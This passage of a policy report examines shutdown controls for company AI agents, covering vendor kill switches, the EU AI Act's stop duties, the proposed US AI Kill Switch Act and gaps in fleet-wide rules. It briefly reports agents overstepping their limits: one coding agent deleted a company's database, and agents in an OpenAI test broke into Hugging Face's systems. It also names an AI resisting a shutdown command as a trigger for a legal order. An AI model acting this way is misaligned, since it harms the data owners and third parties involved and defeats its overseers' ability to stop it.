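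None of this shows what customers asked for in 2025. Their private requests to vendors would be better evidence than any survey of how they manage agents now. Weak demand is still a plausible reason vendors were slow, especially to build controls such as kill switches, which are useful only when something goes wrong.

### How long Apple took with the iPhone

Vendors of agents weren't especially slow compared with Apple, which took three years to offer central management of iPhones. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and many early buyers used it for work before their employers could manage it. In July 2008, an update let companies erase an iPhone remotely through their Microsoft Exchange mail server. In June 2010, Apple released a management protocol that lets a central server configure, lock and erase phones. Automatic enrolment of new phones followed in 2014.

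| Control | iPhone, from first sale | Agents, from Claude Code's general release in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote stop | About 1 year, to erase a phone | About 17 months, to CrowdStrike's kill switch |
| Central management | 3 years | About 1 year, to the launch of Agent 365 |
| Automatic enrolment | More than 6 years | About 1 year, for agents on some Microsoft platforms |

OpenClaw went from its first release to a pilot of OpenClaw Enterprise in about ten months. By that measure, central management arrived about two years faster for agents than for iPhones.

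The comparison somewhat favors the agent vendors, though, because their controls are weaker. Erasing an iPhone in 2008 removed the company's mail and everything else on the phone. CrowdStrike's switch only blocks calls to a model through a gateway, and Agent 365 can do little to stop many of the agents it lists. There is not yet a full equivalent of Apple's 2010 protocol, with the same commands for every enrolled agent.

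Vendors of agents also had more experience than Apple did. Microsoft had managed computers through Intune since 2011 and knew what administrators expect from a console. Apple could follow the example of BlackBerry, whose phones companies could already erase remotely, but it had to build the controls for a new operating system.

An unmanaged iPhone could also do less damage than an unmanaged AI agent. It might leak mail if someone lost it, but it didn't delete databases or email customers on its own. It is therefore fair to call the vendors slow given the harm their products could do, but not compared with how long such controls usually take to build.

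### Stop duties in the EU AI Act

Vendors had some legal warning that they would need stop controls. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and two of its articles deal with stopping an AI system. Both apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. An agent that sorts job applications for the wholesaler would probably count as high-risk, but one that sets the price of chairs probably wouldn't.

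Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Reaching one could be the hardest part of stopping an agent that is halfway through changing a database.

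Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent way to discover the risk.

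These roles can also change. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes what a system is for in a way that makes it high-risk. If the wholesaler turned a general-purpose agent into one that rejects job applicants, it could become responsible for the stop button, but it would still depend on the original vendor for the model and probably for the harness. The vendor would owe it information and technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act, this help is meant for proving compliance, not for stopping the system.

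No public authority can press the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The notification duties require one company to notify the next, but none of them requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

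The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gave vendors preparing for the August 2026 deadline 16 more months to finish a stop button. The original deadline may have encouraged some of the products released in 2026, but the spread of OpenClaw and the previous year's attacks could explain their timing just as well.

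### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, the US government got a leading model taken offline without any law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of approved organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the weakness that concerned the government.

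A company whose agents depended on Fable 5 would have lost them for more than two weeks, even if it had done nothing wrong. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used the episode to argue for a dedicated law. He wrote that the government had no options under the export order between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

On 23 July Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress to create such options. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, even if another company trained the model. A large software vendor that sells agents built on someone else's model might therefore have to comply, but the wholesaler, which only uses agents,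 would not.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the whole system down

The Department of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown command or causing at least ten deaths. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar check, which goes further than the notifications in the EU Act. A company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

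The list of incidents also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Taken literally, this could include the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, although that damage was far below the bill's $100 million threshold for economic harm. The department would have to decide whether such an incident justified an order.

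The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The exception is awkward because Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside the test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The government might argue that the agents left the test when they reached Hugging Face, but the bill also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

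Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 30 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

The bill has several critics. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece reposted by the University of Florida, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a mandatory switch won't solve the problem and will expose critical infrastructure to new dangers. They would prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience. The CyberScoop opinion piece warns that "you don't secure a system by building a way to break into it". It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave officials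 a way to read protected messages.

The attack on Stryker shows that this danger is real, but the comparison with the Clipper Chip goes too far. The bill would let the government order a company to act, without giving officials direct access to the system. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw a model from all its users, so the switch that critics worry about already partly exists. The bill could still increase the risk if companies had to build new shutdown systems quickly to comply.

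*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers haven't settled who should trigger a kill switch, what it should turn off and when its use is justified. Lieu's bill is clearer about who can trigger a shutdown than about when, because it defines losing control loosely. Perez adds that the government could act only after an incident, and that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

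Two other bills followed in September. The AI Emergency Button Act also proposes a kill switch. The Stop Rogue AI Act may matter more to companies that use agents, because it would have the standards agency NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling them. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see agents running on networks or verify who built them, McEachran reported. His bill addresses the identity problem that Otsuka and colleagues describe, while Lieu's assumes the government already knows which system to stop.

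### Whether any rule covers a whole fleet

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Most of the seven deal with a service, such as a chatbot that spreads illegal content. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. None provides for stopping it in several places at once, such as at both the model and its connections to tools.

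Perez doesn't directly discuss company fleets of agents, but none of the rules described in the study appears to require an ordinary company to list all its agents or be able to stop them together. For example, the wholesaler might have 40 agents, of which only the one that screens job applicants is high-risk under EU law. Once Article 26 applies, the wholesaler will have to suspend that agent if it becomes dangerous, but it won't have to do anything under Article 26 about the other 39, even if a faulty connector affects all 40.

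South Korea's law comes closest. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Because this power covers users, an agency could presumably order a company to stop several agents at once. But the law doesn't specify which agency should act, and the ministry can only recommend that developers build the shutdown feature. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order them to do so.

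Perez proposes that everyone who controls one of the six places should have to maintain a way to stop the agent there, and that they should agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into service. Under this proposal, a government agency could also send an emergency order to a cloud company or gateway operator. This would help with an agent whose parts belong to five companies, but each company would still have to keep track of its own fleet.

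Perez left out laws that regulate an existing activity, such as driving or hiring, so rules for particular industries may require more. General liability law could also put pressure on companies. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority, because other agents have already done irreversible damage. They also think directors should expect employees to use agents without approval, so not knowing about an agent would be a weak defence.

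Courts and tribunals have already refused to let companies blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A wholesaler whose mailer promised 400 customers a false discount could face a similar claim. The wholesaler would then have to explain why nobody could find the mailer and turn it off, even though no AI law had required a kill switch.
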